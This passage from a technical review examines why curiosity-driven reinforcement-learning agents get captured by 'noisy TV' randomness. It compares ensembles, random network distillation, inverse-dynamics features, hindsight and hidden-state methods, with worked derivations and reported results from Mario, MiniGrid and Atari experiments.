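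The ensembles did worse in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where the agents trained without the game score. An extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph from a large collection. Ensemble disagreement, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features were all vulnerable. When random pixels replaced the photographs in Mario, the ensembles did considerably worse still. The aleatoric mapping agent was the only method that did not fail badly.

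Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that ensembles and random network distillation stop approximating epistemic uncertainty well when the television can show many new pictures. The contrast between MiniGrid and the games is consistent with this, although the agents in the two tests also differed in their networks, their training algorithms and whether they received a task reward.

The study shows the rival methods' losses as curves averaged over five runs, without figures. It does give figures for its own method under different settings. At a place where the error has settled at E, the reward subtracts w × E/λ, so the ratio w/λ gives the multiple of the settled error that the agent discounts:

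| Environment and measure | w/λ | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, new states visited | 20 | 115 | 107 |
| | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| Mario, furthest distance | 20 | 598 | 641 |
| | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |

In Mario, the television reduced the distance only when the agent subtracted less than the full settled error, as the formula predicts. In MiniGrid, subtracting the full error once should have been enough, but the agent found only 5 new states with the television, against 85 without it. The researchers found that MiniGrid's sparse observations make the network less likely to predict uncertainty. They compensated by setting λ to 0.1, which would make a network overestimate the noise tenfold if it fitted its errors freely. They also limited the reward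 to values between 0 and 1, so that overestimating the noise could not make the reward negative.

Success at these settings is weaker evidence of a good estimate than it seems. The main Mario experiments used a ratio of 2, which gives the agent a negative average reward at a television it knows well. Such an agent avoids noise, so it could leave the television with only a rough estimate of what it has left to learn. Furutanpey and Dustdar deliberately include this kind of penalty by setting their target to the expected surprise minus more than its entire irreducible part. An agent that avoids noise will also tend to avoid noisy places where it could still learn something. In Mario, a ratio of 1 did at least as well as 2, so the penalty was not needed there.

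Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random positions whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent with inverse-dynamics features explored at first, then settled into driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. Adding the second head to the same features let the agent avoid the trap. In the 2021 version of their paper, they report that the trapped agent's rising game score made it seem to be making progress, even though it was covering less of the maze. The score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car.

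### An unfamiliar television has something to teach

If the number of pictures matters, even an agent that estimates its own ignorance perfectly should be slow to lose interest in a television that can show many of them. Suppose the television shows one of K pictures at each step, with fixed probabilities p₁, …, p_K that the agent doesn't know. After n viewings, the agent estimates each pᵢ as the fraction of viewings that showed picture i, and the variance of that estimate is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n.

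By the surprisal identity, the information gain is the expected surprisal beyond what an observer who knew the probabilities would have. For small errors in the estimates, this excess is approximately the sum over all pictures of

(estimate − p)² / (2p)

in natural units. Replacing the squared error by its average, p(1 − p)/n, turns each term into (1 − p)/(2n). The probabilities add up to 1, so the K terms add up to (K − 1)/(2n). Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

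information gain per viewing ≈ (K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

With 1,000 pictures, the next viewing after the first 10,000 still provides about 0.07 bits of information. The gain falls to 0.01 bits only after about 72,000 viewings.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent recognises every picture but knows nothing that relates one picture to another. n must also be several times K, so that the agent has seen each picture repeatedly. When n is smaller, the formula overstates the gain. An agent that initially treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely gains about 0.6 bits from its first viewing.

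A reward of 0.07 bits per viewing is enough to keep an agent watching the television once it has explored everything else within reach. At γ = 0.99, the discounted future reward from watching is about 7.1 bits after 10,000 viewings, slightly more than the reward from a corridor of seven new cells at 1 bit each. An agent that could visit those cells and then return to the television would get more reward by going, so this incentive to watch is much weaker than the one surprisal creates.

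Information gain is hard to estimate because it becomes a tiny fraction of the surprisal. If the 1,000 pictures are equally likely, each viewing carries about 10 bits of surprisal, and after 10,000 viewings less than 1 per cent of that is information gain. An agent that underestimates the noise by 1 per cent overestimates the gain from the television by about 0.1 bits, which is more than the true gain.

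The answer also depends heavily on what the agent assumes in advance, even when it calculates its information gain correctly. Suppose the agent watches static on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, each showing one of 256 shades of grey at random. If it assumes that all pixels follow the same unknown distribution, every viewing supplies 7,056 samples of that distribution, and after 10,000 viewings the next one provides about 0.02 bits of information. If it assumes that each pixel may have its own distribution, it has 7,056 distributions to learn, and after the same 10,000 viewings the next one would provide about 130 bits.

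### Rewards from a sequence model's predictions

A world model that learned much faster would shorten the delay. Elmoznino and colleagues examined a sequence model that needs no training in the new environment. They trained it in advance on records from many environments and then froze it. It adapts to a new environment by reading the record so far, which is called in-context learning. For the theory, they assume that its predictions exactly follow Bayes' rule, and they ask whether an agent can calculate its information gain from those predictions alone.

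In general, the agent cannot tell ignorance from chance in time. Elmoznino and colleagues consider every reward computed from a finite number of predicted probabilities, each the probability of some observations in the record given other parts of it. They prove that for each such reward there is an environment in which its expected value differs from the information gain. The theorem covers partly random environments in which the current state affects the next one.

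Suppose a lamp switches between on and off with probability θ at each step. One agent is certain that θ is 0.25. Another thinks θ is either 0.05 or 0.45, with equal probability. Both forecast a switch at the next step with probability 0.25, so any reward based on that forecast is the same for both. But the first agent has nothing to learn about θ, while the second expects to gain 0.17 bits of information about it by observing the next step.

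These two agents would make different forecasts after watching the lamp for another step. The proof shows that the same problem arises again with a longer record. The forecast for a sequence of Q observations depends on the agent's beliefs only through the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to the power Q − 1, and two different sets of beliefs can share all of those averages. The information gain also depends on the average entropy of a switch, which no finite list of such averages determines.

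The theorem does not set a minimum size for the error. For the lamp, the smallest achievable error shrinks as the record gets longer, because polynomials in θ can approximate the entropy arbitrarily closely. The theorem rules out a formula that is exact in every environment, but a useful approximation may still exist.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose one, which they call the summed reward. For each observation, the agent asks how well the model predicts everything that comes afterwards, once with that observation in the record and once with it masked. The reward is the total improvement in the log-probabilities. On average this works out as

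summed reward = information gain + abductive term − residual

The residual is the information the observation would still give about the environment to someone who had seen everything that came after it. It goes to zero as the record grows. The abductive term is the information the current state gives about the next one even when the environment is fully known, and it remains however long the record is.

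Suppose the agent knows that the lamp switches with probability 0.1. If it can see the lamp now, its uncertainty about the next step is 0.47 bits. If the current state is masked and it knows only the previous one, its uncertainty is 0.68 bits. The summed reward therefore gives the agent about 0.21 bits per step for watching the lamp, even though it has nothing left to learn about it. More data would not remove this reward, so a slowly flickering light could hold the agent's attention indefinitely. Television static would not, because one random frame gives no information about the next and so the agent earns no reward for watching.

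Leaving a gap between the observation and the predictions it should improve would weaken this bias, provided that the influence of past events on the environment gradually fades. To remove the bias completely, both the gap and the record after it would have to grow without limit. Elmoznino and colleagues consider this impractical because sequence models predict poorly across long unobserved stretches.

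### Where the estimate can succeed

The abductive term disappears when the outcome of an action depends on the environment but not on the current state, as in separate laboratory experiments or queries to an unknown function. In these settings, the expected summed reward never exceeds the information gain and approaches it as the record grows.

A second reward is an upper bound on the information gain. It is a form of one-step learning progress, the improvement in predicting an observation after learning from that same observation. In most environments a sequence model cannot calculate it, because the model would have to apply what it has just learned to an earlier state. But when outcomes don't depend on the state, the agent can add the observation to the record and use the model to predict the outcome of repeating the action.

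This reward is too high for the same reason that one-step progress gave false rewards in the *Curiosity-Critic* grid. The excess shrinks for an exact Bayesian learner, because each new observation changes its beliefs less than the last. But it shrinks only as the information gain itself does, so the summed reward has an advantage early in a long record.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested both rewards in three tasks of this kind. They plot the scores without listing them, but the rankings are clear:

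- **Function estimation.** The agent took 26 measurements, choosing from 64 locations. The noise had a variance of 5 on half of the checkerboard and almost zero on the other half, while the function itself had a variance of 1. Policies trained on either reward matched one trained directly on the task. A policy trained on surprisal did worse than random choice.
- **Mastermind.** The code had seven pegs in six colours, which gives 279,936 possibilities, and the agent had eight guesses. Both rewards still led to good guesses when one colour was corrupted.
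- **Alchemy.** The agent combined stones with potions to discover the rules that transform them, and the researchers tested its model on ten transitions it had not seen. When one type of stone gave random results, the summed reward did best and surprisal fell below random choice.

In the first task, the first measurement at a noisy location is calculated to yield about 0.13 bits of information about the function's value there, but its expected surprisal is about 1.3 bits higher than at a quiet location. A policy trained on surprisal is therefore rewarded more for measuring where it learns least.

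These experiments are the best support for the view that estimation is the problem. With accurate predictions and a suitable reward, the agents dealt with noise within a few dozen steps, whereas dealing with the many-picture television takes tens of thousands. But much of the learning happened beforehand. In the function task, the noise pattern was the same in every episode, so the policy could learn during training which locations to avoid. Mastermind is a harder test because the corrupted colour changed from game to game and the agent did not know which colour was corrupted.

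None of the three tasks lets the current state affect the next outcome, so none of them tests the case in which the theory predicts a lasting bias. An agent walking through a maze is in that case. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that a model trained on randomly chosen actions may predict badly once a policy starts to seek out informative ones. A reward that compares two predictions is partly protected against this because errors common to both cancel, but surprisal has no such protection.

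### Slow estimates and permanent capture

Slow estimation explains why an agent spends too long at a television, but not why it would never leave. The information gain from the many-picture television falls in proportion to 1/n. Ensemble disagreement should fall too, as Sekar and colleagues expect, because the models' predictions converge. Eventually, any unexplored place within reach offers a larger reward than the next picture. If an agent never leaves, either its estimate stays wrong however much data it collects, or something other than the estimate keeps it there.

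Some estimates do remain wrong. The summed reward keeps its bias at the flickering lamp even with perfect predictions. Ensembles can have a similar problem if their models never stop adjusting. Suppose each model moves its prediction a fraction η of the way towards every outcome it learns from, and each learns from its own random selection of outcomes. At the black-and-white pixel, the variance across the models then settles at

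¼ × η / (2 − η)

With η = 0.01, this is about 0.0013. The reward is tiny but permanent, whereas in a corridor without randomness the models come to agree completely and the reward disappears. Once the agent has explored everything else, only the television still gives a reward. Shrinking the steps over time would fix this, but the models would then learn more slowly about new places.

Both are failures of estimation that more time would not fix. The claim that the agent cannot tell ignorance from chance in time applies to other cases, in which the estimate is improving but training ends before the agent can tell the two apart. For a television with 50,000 equally likely photographs, the formula gives an information gain of 0.036 bits per viewing after a million viewings. An agent still watching at that point would look trapped, even if it was about to leave.

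## The view that noise enters through the features

On this view, curiosity fails because the agent predicts, or counts, the wrong description of the world. A raw image of a room with a television mixes the static on the screen with the walls and doors. If the agent used features that kept the walls and doors and dropped the static, what remained would be nearly deterministic, and plain prediction error would be a good reward. The agent would then not need to estimate how random the television is.

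### Keeping what reveals the action

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that stays curious about leaves moving in a breeze. The paper sorts whatever can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a car someone else is driving), and things it cannot control that do not affect it, such as the leaves. Good features should describe the first two groups and leave out the third.

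Their method learns inverse-dynamics features and computes the reward from them as follows:

1. An encoder turns each observation s into a list of numbers, φ(s).
2. An inverse model receives φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve the guess.
3. A forward model predicts φ(sₜ₊₁) from φ(sₜ) and the action.
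4. The intrinsic reward is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and the actual φ(sₜ₊₁).

Nothing in the training objective rewards the encoder for keeping information that does not help to identify the action. The objective weights the inverse model's error by 0.8 and the forward model's by 0.2, so it also mildly penalises features that are hard to predict.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in VizDoom, a 3D game environment, using a map of nine rooms. The agent earned +1 for finding a vest at least 270 steps away, and white noise covered a fixed 40 per cent of its view. The agent with inverse-dynamics features achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels struggled, although it had learned about as quickly as the other agent without noise.

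The features filtered out the noise, but this was not a test of a noisy TV. The noise covered the same part of the view everywhere, so it could not draw the agent to any particular place, and no action switched it on. The pixel agent may instead have failed because it received a steady bonus for every step and each episode ended when it found the vest, which gave it a reason not to finish.

### Why a remote control defeats the filter

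Suppose an agent has four actions: step forward, turn, stand still and press a remote control. A wall in front of it shows a new random pattern at every step. The pattern changes whatever the agent does, so it carries no information about the action, and the encoder can drop it without worsening the guess of which action the agent took.

Suppose the wall is replaced by a television that changes its picture only when the agent presses the remote. Stepping and turning shift the whole view, so the inverse model can identify them without the picture. Standing still and pressing the remote both leave the view in place, so they differ only in what happens to the picture. If the encoder dropped the picture, the inverse model could not distinguish these two actions.

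The inverse model can detect a change only if the encoder gives different features to different pictures. Suppose the encoder processes each frame separately and sorts the pictures into m equally common groups. The inverse model then detects a change with probability 1 − 1/m, but the forward model cannot predict which group will come next, so every press produces log₂ m bits of surprisal. With two groups, the inverse model detects half of the changes and each press produces 1 bit. With 16 groups, it detects 94 per cent and each press produces 4 bits, so features that identify the action better also add more noise to the reward.

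In principle, the network could keep the noise out of its features. In Pathak and colleagues' system, each observation contains four successive frames, so the encoder could detect that the picture had just changed and discard the picture itself. The forward model could then predict that signal perfectly from the action. The slow learning in the 2018 Unity maze, where the agent could change the channel, suggests that networks do not reliably learn this solution.

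Inverse-dynamics features can also discard too much information. Suppose an agent moves one cell left or right in a corridor of numbered cells. The inverse model can tell the two moves apart using only the remainder when the cell number is divided by three. A move to the right changes the remainder from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0, and a move to the left reverses these changes. Features that keep only this remainder identify every action, but they make cell 4 look the same as cell 1. After a few steps the agent has nothing left to predict, however long the corridor is.

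### What theory guarantees for uncontrollable noise

Inferring actions over several steps would expose this shortcut. Four moves to the right lead to a cell with the same remainder as three moves to the left and one to the right, but the two cells are six apart. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) uses inference over several steps and defines the noise it is meant to handle. It divides the environment's true state into an endogenous part, which the agent can influence, and an exogenous part, which changes by its own rules whatever the agent does and never affects the endogenous part. Two different states never produce the same observation, so a perfect encoder could always recover the endogenous part. The exogenous part can be arbitrarily large and can have patterns over time, like a television showing films.

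According to *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), Efroni and colleagues started the study of efficient learning in this setting, and practical filters, including inverse-dynamics features, lack theoretical guarantees.

A result in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why such noise need not make exploration harder. It concerns coverability, a measure of how well one body of experience could represent everything that any policy might encounter. Let d(s) be the probability that some policy reaches endogenous state s, and μ(s) the share of the experience that comes from s. Coverage is poor where d(s)/μ(s) is large. If the noise takes the value ξ with probability q(ξ), independently of the state and the policy, adding it changes the ratio to

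d(s) q(ξ) / [μ(s) q(ξ)] = d(s) / μ(s)

The noise cancels, so coverability stays the same even if every wall is a television.

This is good support for the view that noise enters through the features. There is a description that leaves out the noise, and the noise would not reduce an ideal learner's coverage. But the definition of exogenous noise excludes the TV with a remote control, because what appears on the screen depends on the agent's action.

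### Predicting a network that never changes

In random network distillation, Burda and colleagues changed what the agent has to predict. Two neural networks receive the current observation x. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor g learns, from the observations the agent collects, to reproduce the target's output. The reward is

‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The target always gives the same output for the same observation, and the designers can choose one that the predictor can match exactly. This removes two of the four sources of prediction error: randomness in the target and a predictor that cannot fit it.

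The error then works as a novelty bonus, because it is high for observations unlike those the predictor has learned from. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on this bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. With the game score added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

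A television showing static can still attract this agent, because each random frame is a new input to the predictor, even though the target's output for any given frame is fixed. How much bonus new static produces depends on how well the predictor generalises, and real networks fall between two extremes. If the target's outputs were simple weighted sums of 7,056 pixels, a predictor of the same form could match it exactly after 7,056 sufficiently varied frames, and new static would then produce no bonus. If the predictor learned each frame separately, new static would produce the full bonus forever.

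A predictor that learns each picture in a fixed collection separately acts much like a counter. A common count bonus is 1/√n for an observation the agent has seen n times. Suppose a television shows one of 50,000 photographs at random each time the agent presses a button. After a million presses, the agent has seen each photograph about 20 times, and the next press still earns about 0.22, as much as a corridor cell it has visited 20 times. Viteri and colleagues also treat count bonuses as a case where variation can earn reward without giving evidence about the world.

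A novelty bonus also fails to reward some kinds of learning, because it depends on what the agent sees and not on what its actions do. In a room with ten switches and ten lamps, an agent that had already seen every pattern of lights would get no reward for learning which switch controls which lamp.

### Comparing with the rest of the episode

Another type of novelty bonus compares each observation with a memory of the current episode. The episodic curiosity method of Savinov and colleagues rewards the agent when a trained network classifies the current observation as more than a few steps away from everything in memory. In principle, changing the picture with the remote control should earn no bonus, since every picture is one press away from every other. But the network estimates distance from the images, and it may classify a photograph unlike anything in its training data as far away.

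Methods that measure how different two images look have more trouble with static. If frames are 84 by 84 pixels and each pixel's brightness is drawn at random between 0 and 1, almost any two frames are about 34.3 units apart, because the differences average out over so many pixels. Even with 1,000 frames in memory, the nearest one to a new frame is typically still about 33.5 units away, so the bonus hardly falls. The memory also empties when an episode ends, which restores the bonus for images the agent has already seen. This fits the digit experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which the episodic method EDT kept giving higher rewards for random images.

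### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) keeps the noise and gives it to the world model as an extra input. In the paper's example, an agent bets that a hidden die shows six and loses. An agent that knows the rules could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards it can infer that the die showed another number, which explains the loss. An agent that did not know the rules could not explain the result even in hindsight. The error that remains once the model is given the random part should therefore measure what the agent still has to learn.

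The method relies on a mathematical fact. Any random environment can be written as

next state = f(state, action, z)

where f is a fixed function and z is a random variable that does not depend on the state or the action. The agent has to learn both f and a suitable z, using three networks:

- **The generator** looks at the state, the action and the next state, and proposes a value of z.
- **The reconstructor** predicts the next state from the state, the action and z.
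- **The critic** tries to pick out the z that belongs to a given state and action from a batch of alternatives. The generator learns to make this impossible.

Without the critic, the generator could copy the whole next state into z. Reconstruction would be perfect everywhere, and the reward would disappear before the agent had explored anything. The critic keeps z independent of the state and the action, so z cannot carry what they determine. The reconstructor has to learn that part, and its remaining error is the reward.

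Suppose the agent has a remote control that changes the picture on a screen, and let z be the picture that would appear if the agent pressed it. After a press, the screen shows z, and otherwise it keeps the old picture. The distribution of z is the same whatever the agent does, so z carries no information about the action. When the agent does not press, the outcome contains no information about z, so the generator has to sample a picture at random, because a blank z would reveal that the agent had not pressed.

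Jarrett and colleagues analyze a reward with two parts: the reconstruction error divided by a constant λ, and a measure of how much z depends on the state and action. They prove that if λ is small enough, the reward is never less than the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned model from the real environment. They also prove that the reward falls to zero once training is complete, provided the networks can represent the solution. This is a stronger kind of result than the theorem for Learning Progress Monitoring, which sets only a minimum. For discrete outcomes, any λ up to 1/π, or about 0.32, is small enough. However, the experiments used λ = 1 to train the model, and the policy's reward left out the dependence term because it had stayed close to zero. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the reward in the experiments stays above the divergence.

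### How hindsight performed

Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts features it learns for itself, and called the result BYOL-Hindsight. They first tested it in a small maze with four moving blocks. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 area around itself and had no task reward. A marker behind each block recorded how far the agent got, and the researchers ran each method three times:

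| Source of noise | BYOL-Explore | Random network distillation | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four, then lost interest | Reached all four markers |
| Blocks moving at random | Rarely got past the first two markers | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels on a quarter of frames | Did worse than with random blocks | Did worse than with random blocks | Explored as well, after a slightly longer delay |
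| Random pixels whenever the agent idled | Got stuck idling at once | Did much worse | Explored as well as without noise |

The results for random network distillation fit the account above. A block has few possible positions, which soon become familiar, but random pixels are new every time.

Random pixels on a quarter of all frames, like the white noise in VizDoom, did harm even though they cannot draw the agent to any particular place. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the noise was so large that it drowned out everything else in the environment. This differs from capture, in which the agent chooses the noise.

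In the Atari game Bank Heist, which contains the natural trap that Mavor-Parker and colleagues found, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately. BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher, whether or not its reward included the game score. The score is an imperfect measure of exploration here. After 1.2 million training steps, the agent that received the game score earned almost 20,000 points per episode, compared with 2,000 for the agent driven by curiosity alone, which later overtook it. Jarrett and colleagues think the agent that received the score spent longer in each city collecting small rewards, which slowed its progress to new cities.

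Jarrett and colleagues added "sticky actions" to Montezuma's Revenge, so that the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. BYOL-Explore stalled almost immediately without the game score and did only marginally better with it. BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms with or without the score, though it found about 25 per cent fewer than in the ordinary game and scored about 75 per cent less per episode. Jarrett and colleagues explain the gap by noting that sticky actions also make the game harder to survive. The agent reached later rooms at some point in training but spent most of its time in earlier ones. In the ordinary game, BYOL-Hindsight found as many rooms as BYOL-Explore. It also improved scores in most of the ten hardest exploration games on Atari, though with only one run per game.

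Another version of Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test of whether the right features could leave the noise out. The researchers added noise to every pixel, so the encoder could not avoid it by ignoring part of the screen. Each pixel's noise drifted randomly from its previous value, by a step whose size depended on the action. BYOL-Explore's performance dropped sharply, while BYOL-Hindsight's dropped less.

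They also checked what z contained by adding a strip of random grey patches to the bottom of the screen. The distribution of the shades depended on the previous action. A network given z and the action could rebuild the strip but not the main picture. With z alone, it did poorly on both. The generator had evidently stored the noise in a form that couldn't be decoded without the action, as the method requires.

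The separation still depends on training. Some noise remains in the reward if z is too small, but a very large z is harder to keep independent of the state and action. Jarrett and colleagues used a z of 256 numbers in every environment without tuning. They warn that even a tiny leak could matter in Montezuma's Revenge, because the room number alone determines much of what is on the screen.

### Rewarding changes in a hidden state

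In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) reward an agent for changes in its internal description of its situation. The agent's world model holds a belief about a hidden state z before each observation and revises it afterwards. The reward, called hidden-state curiosity, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old belief from the new one. They derive it from the free energy principle, a theory that the brain minimises a bound on its own surprise.

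They argue that an observation full of noise need not change the belief if the agent already expects noise. Whether this works depends on what z describes. If z recorded the colour of a wall that changed at random, every new colour would change the belief and earn a reward. In their model, training reduces

β × (change in belief) − (accuracy in predicting the next observation)

with β = 0.03. Recording today's random colour costs something under the first term, and it does not help to predict tomorrow's. The model therefore has a reason to leave the colour out of z.

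Hidden-state curiosity can filter out static, but it can still reward the agent for keeping up with something that changes unpredictably, such as a slowly changing light. The lamp from earlier switches with probability 0.1 at each step. Knowing its present state improves the prediction of the next step by about 0.21 bits. Recording that state changes the belief by 0.47 bits on average, which at β = 0.03 adds a penalty of only about 0.014. The model should therefore keep track of the lamp, and the agent would receive a reward of about 0.47 bits per step for watching it, even after learning exactly how it behaves.

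Tinker and colleagues tested the reward with a simulated duck in a T-shaped maze. A nearby exit gave a reward of 1. A more distant exit, behind an obstacle, gave either 0 or 10 with equal probability. In the noisy version, walls near the worse exit changed colour at random at every step. The researchers trained 360 agents of each type for 500 episodes. Agents rewarded for prediction error did significantly worse when the walls changed colour, and some that also received a bonus for varied actions walked in circles watching the walls. The changing walls did not harm agents with hidden-state curiosity. The colours were redrawn at every step and did not depend on the agent's actions, so this kind of noise should affect hidden-state curiosity the least.

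### Choosing features before knowing what matters

An agent has to know what is irrelevant before it can leave it out, and it explores because it does not know this yet. Suppose a lamp flashes the code to a locked door several rooms away. The agent cannot control the lamp, and until it finds the door, the lamp seems to have no effect on it. Training an encoder to infer the agent's actions would not reward it for keeping the flashes.

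The learning process is also circular, because the encoder learns from what the agent has already done, and the reward from the encoder's features determines what the agent does next. Tinker and colleagues point out that inverse-dynamics features do not work well for interactions the agent has rarely experienced, which are the ones a curious agent most needs to notice.

Sometimes the features need to include the random part of the environment. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies systems driven by random inputs that the agent cannot influence, such as customer demand in a warehouse. In a simple version, tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the order minus the demand. An inverse model can infer the size of the order from the two stock levels only if it also has the demand. Inverse-dynamics features would therefore keep the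 demand, along with its randomness, even though the agent has no control over it. Dropping the demand would make the stock itself unpredictable.

The corrupted Mastermind game that Elmoznino and colleagues used presents a similar difficulty. A single count of correct pegs contains both the noise and the information about the code, so no choice of features could remove the noise and keep all of the information, but a better reward did help.

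Curiosity in Hindsight avoids part of the objection because it separates the predictable parts of an observation from the unpredictable ones, without having to identify which are relevant. A lamp that repeats a fixed code is predictable, so the agent would be rewarded while learning the code, whether or not it had found the door. But the agent has to learn from experience which parts of its observations are predictable. Until the generator has learned to represent a new television's pictures, the reconstructor's error on them includes noise, so the agent is rewarded for watching.

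## The view that policy training is what breaks

A sound reward doesn't help if the agent can't learn to act on it. The algorithm that trains the policy usually assumes that the same action in the same place keeps earning the same reward on average. Intrinsic rewards break this assumption because they shrink as the agent learns. They also fluctuate from one sample to the next. On this view, an agent could end up at a television even though its reward doesn't favor being there.

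Many of these algorithms keep a value estimate for each action, which is a forecast of the discounted sum of rewards that will follow it. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards

reward received + γ × (estimated value of what comes next)

Errors in one estimate therefore spread to the estimates for earlier steps.

### Rewards that change while the policy learns

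Suppose a cell gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit and 0 afterwards, and leads to nothing of value. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the first visit raises the cell's value estimate from 0 to 0.1. The estimate then takes another 22 unrewarded visits to fall below 0.01. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) lists this persistence of old bonuses as a weakness of the standard method, and adds that learning from a moving target takes more data.

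Old bonuses don't necessarily favour a television. They make a corridor the agent has already explored look better than it is, which could even delay the agent from getting stuck at the television. But they waste the agent's time, and the estimates contain no information about places it has never seen.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes a more fundamental problem. A bonus for rarely visited places depends on how often the agent has visited them, but the policy usually doesn't receive those counts as input. The same place therefore gives different rewards for no reason the agent can observe, and there may be no good policy based on the current observation alone.

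Suppose a junction has ten corridors, each of which gives a bonus the first time the agent enters it in an episode. A policy that is given only the agent's position and always makes the same choice there will explore one corridor. If it chooses at random, it needs about 29 trips on average to explore all ten. A policy that is also given which corridors the agent has visited can explore them all in ten trips.

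Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose a remedy called SOFE, which gives the policy the numbers that determine the bonus, such as a table of visit counts. The bonus is then a fixed function of the policy's input. In their mazes, agents with the same count bonus generally explored more of the maze when the counts were included in their input. In a maze whose goal was 75 coordinated actions away, three learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only with SOFE, even though one of them had a memory and could have learned to count visits without it.

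The results were less consistent in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row at each step and must make a long series of correct choices. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to collect the task reward. With DQN, an algorithm that learns action values, SOFE scored higher on the three largest grids, with 0.42 against 0.10 on the largest. With the other two algorithms, DeRL did better in six of the ten comparisons.

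SOFE also gives the agent a record of where it has been. In the junction example, the whole gain comes from that record, not from steadier training. The experiments therefore show that hiding the counts does harm, but not how much of the harm comes from unstable learning. None of these mazes contained a noisy TV. Under surprisal, a familiar noisy TV is one of the few places where the reward does not change, so making rewards stationary would not make the TV less attractive.

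### How Burda and colleagues steadied the training

In the 2018 large-scale study, Burda and colleagues identified two sources of change in the reward. The world model improves as it trains, and any learned features it predicts change too. The first is part of the method, but fixed random features remove the second. They also took several steps to make policy training more stable:

- **Learning algorithm.** They used PPO, which they had found robust without much tuning.
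- **Reward scale.** They divided the rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards.
- **Advantages.** An advantage measures how much better an action did than expected. They rescaled the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- **Inputs.** They normalised observations using 10,000 steps of random play, and normalised the features as well.
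- **Parallel actors.** They typically collected experience from 128 copies of the environment at once.

Rescaling the reward helps the value estimates keep up, but it can also undo the fading that a sound reward relies on. If the only intrinsic reward left is a tiny one at a television, the policy learner receives it at full size once the running estimate has adjusted. Rescaling advantages has a similar weakness, because a batch that contains only chance differences still ends up with a standard deviation of 1.

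In Super Mario Bros., Burda and colleagues raised the number of parallel environments from 128 to 2,048. The agent did much better and reached the 11 levels mentioned earlier. Burda and colleagues took this to suggest that curious agents would improve as the underlying learning algorithms improved.

Their plot compares the two agents after equal numbers of training updates. With 16 times as many environments, each update can draw on 16 times as much experience, which cuts the typical random error in an average to a quarter. But the larger run also gave the agent far more experience to learn from, and Burda and colleagues say they are not claiming it used data better. The result is good evidence that the training set-up limited exploration in a game where they did not see noise capture the agent. It doesn't show whether steadier updates or more experience made the difference.

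### When the bonus drowns the task

Suppose a goal 200 steps away gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The goal is worth 0.99^200, or about 0.13, to the agent now. A television that gives an average intrinsic reward of 1 per step is worth 100β, where β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. Even at β = 0.01, the television is worth 1, more than seven times as much as the goal.

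A perfect policy learner would make the same choice, so the fault is in the combined reward. When the intrinsic reward averages zero, noise can also hide the task reward just by making training harder. If the intrinsic reward has a standard deviation of 1 at every step and β = 0.01, the noise gives the discounted total a standard deviation of about 0.07. Being one step closer to the goal raises the value by only 0.0014. An agent that compared two actions by their total rewards would have to try each about 22,000 times before that difference was twice its standard error. Without the noise, one try of each would be enough.

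Algorithms that build up values step by step need fewer tries than this. Reducing β tenfold would cut the number a hundredfold, but it would also weaken the bonus in places worth exploring.

Experiments on Atari games suggest that no single weight suits every task. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added different bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, and trained each version for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings on the other games. They compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

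| Games | Result |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, and an older count-based bonus reached 5,000; ε-greedy did poorly |
| Six hard exploration games | Bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy on five |
| Easier games | The count-based bonus did worse on every game except Seaquest; random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity matched ε-greedy |

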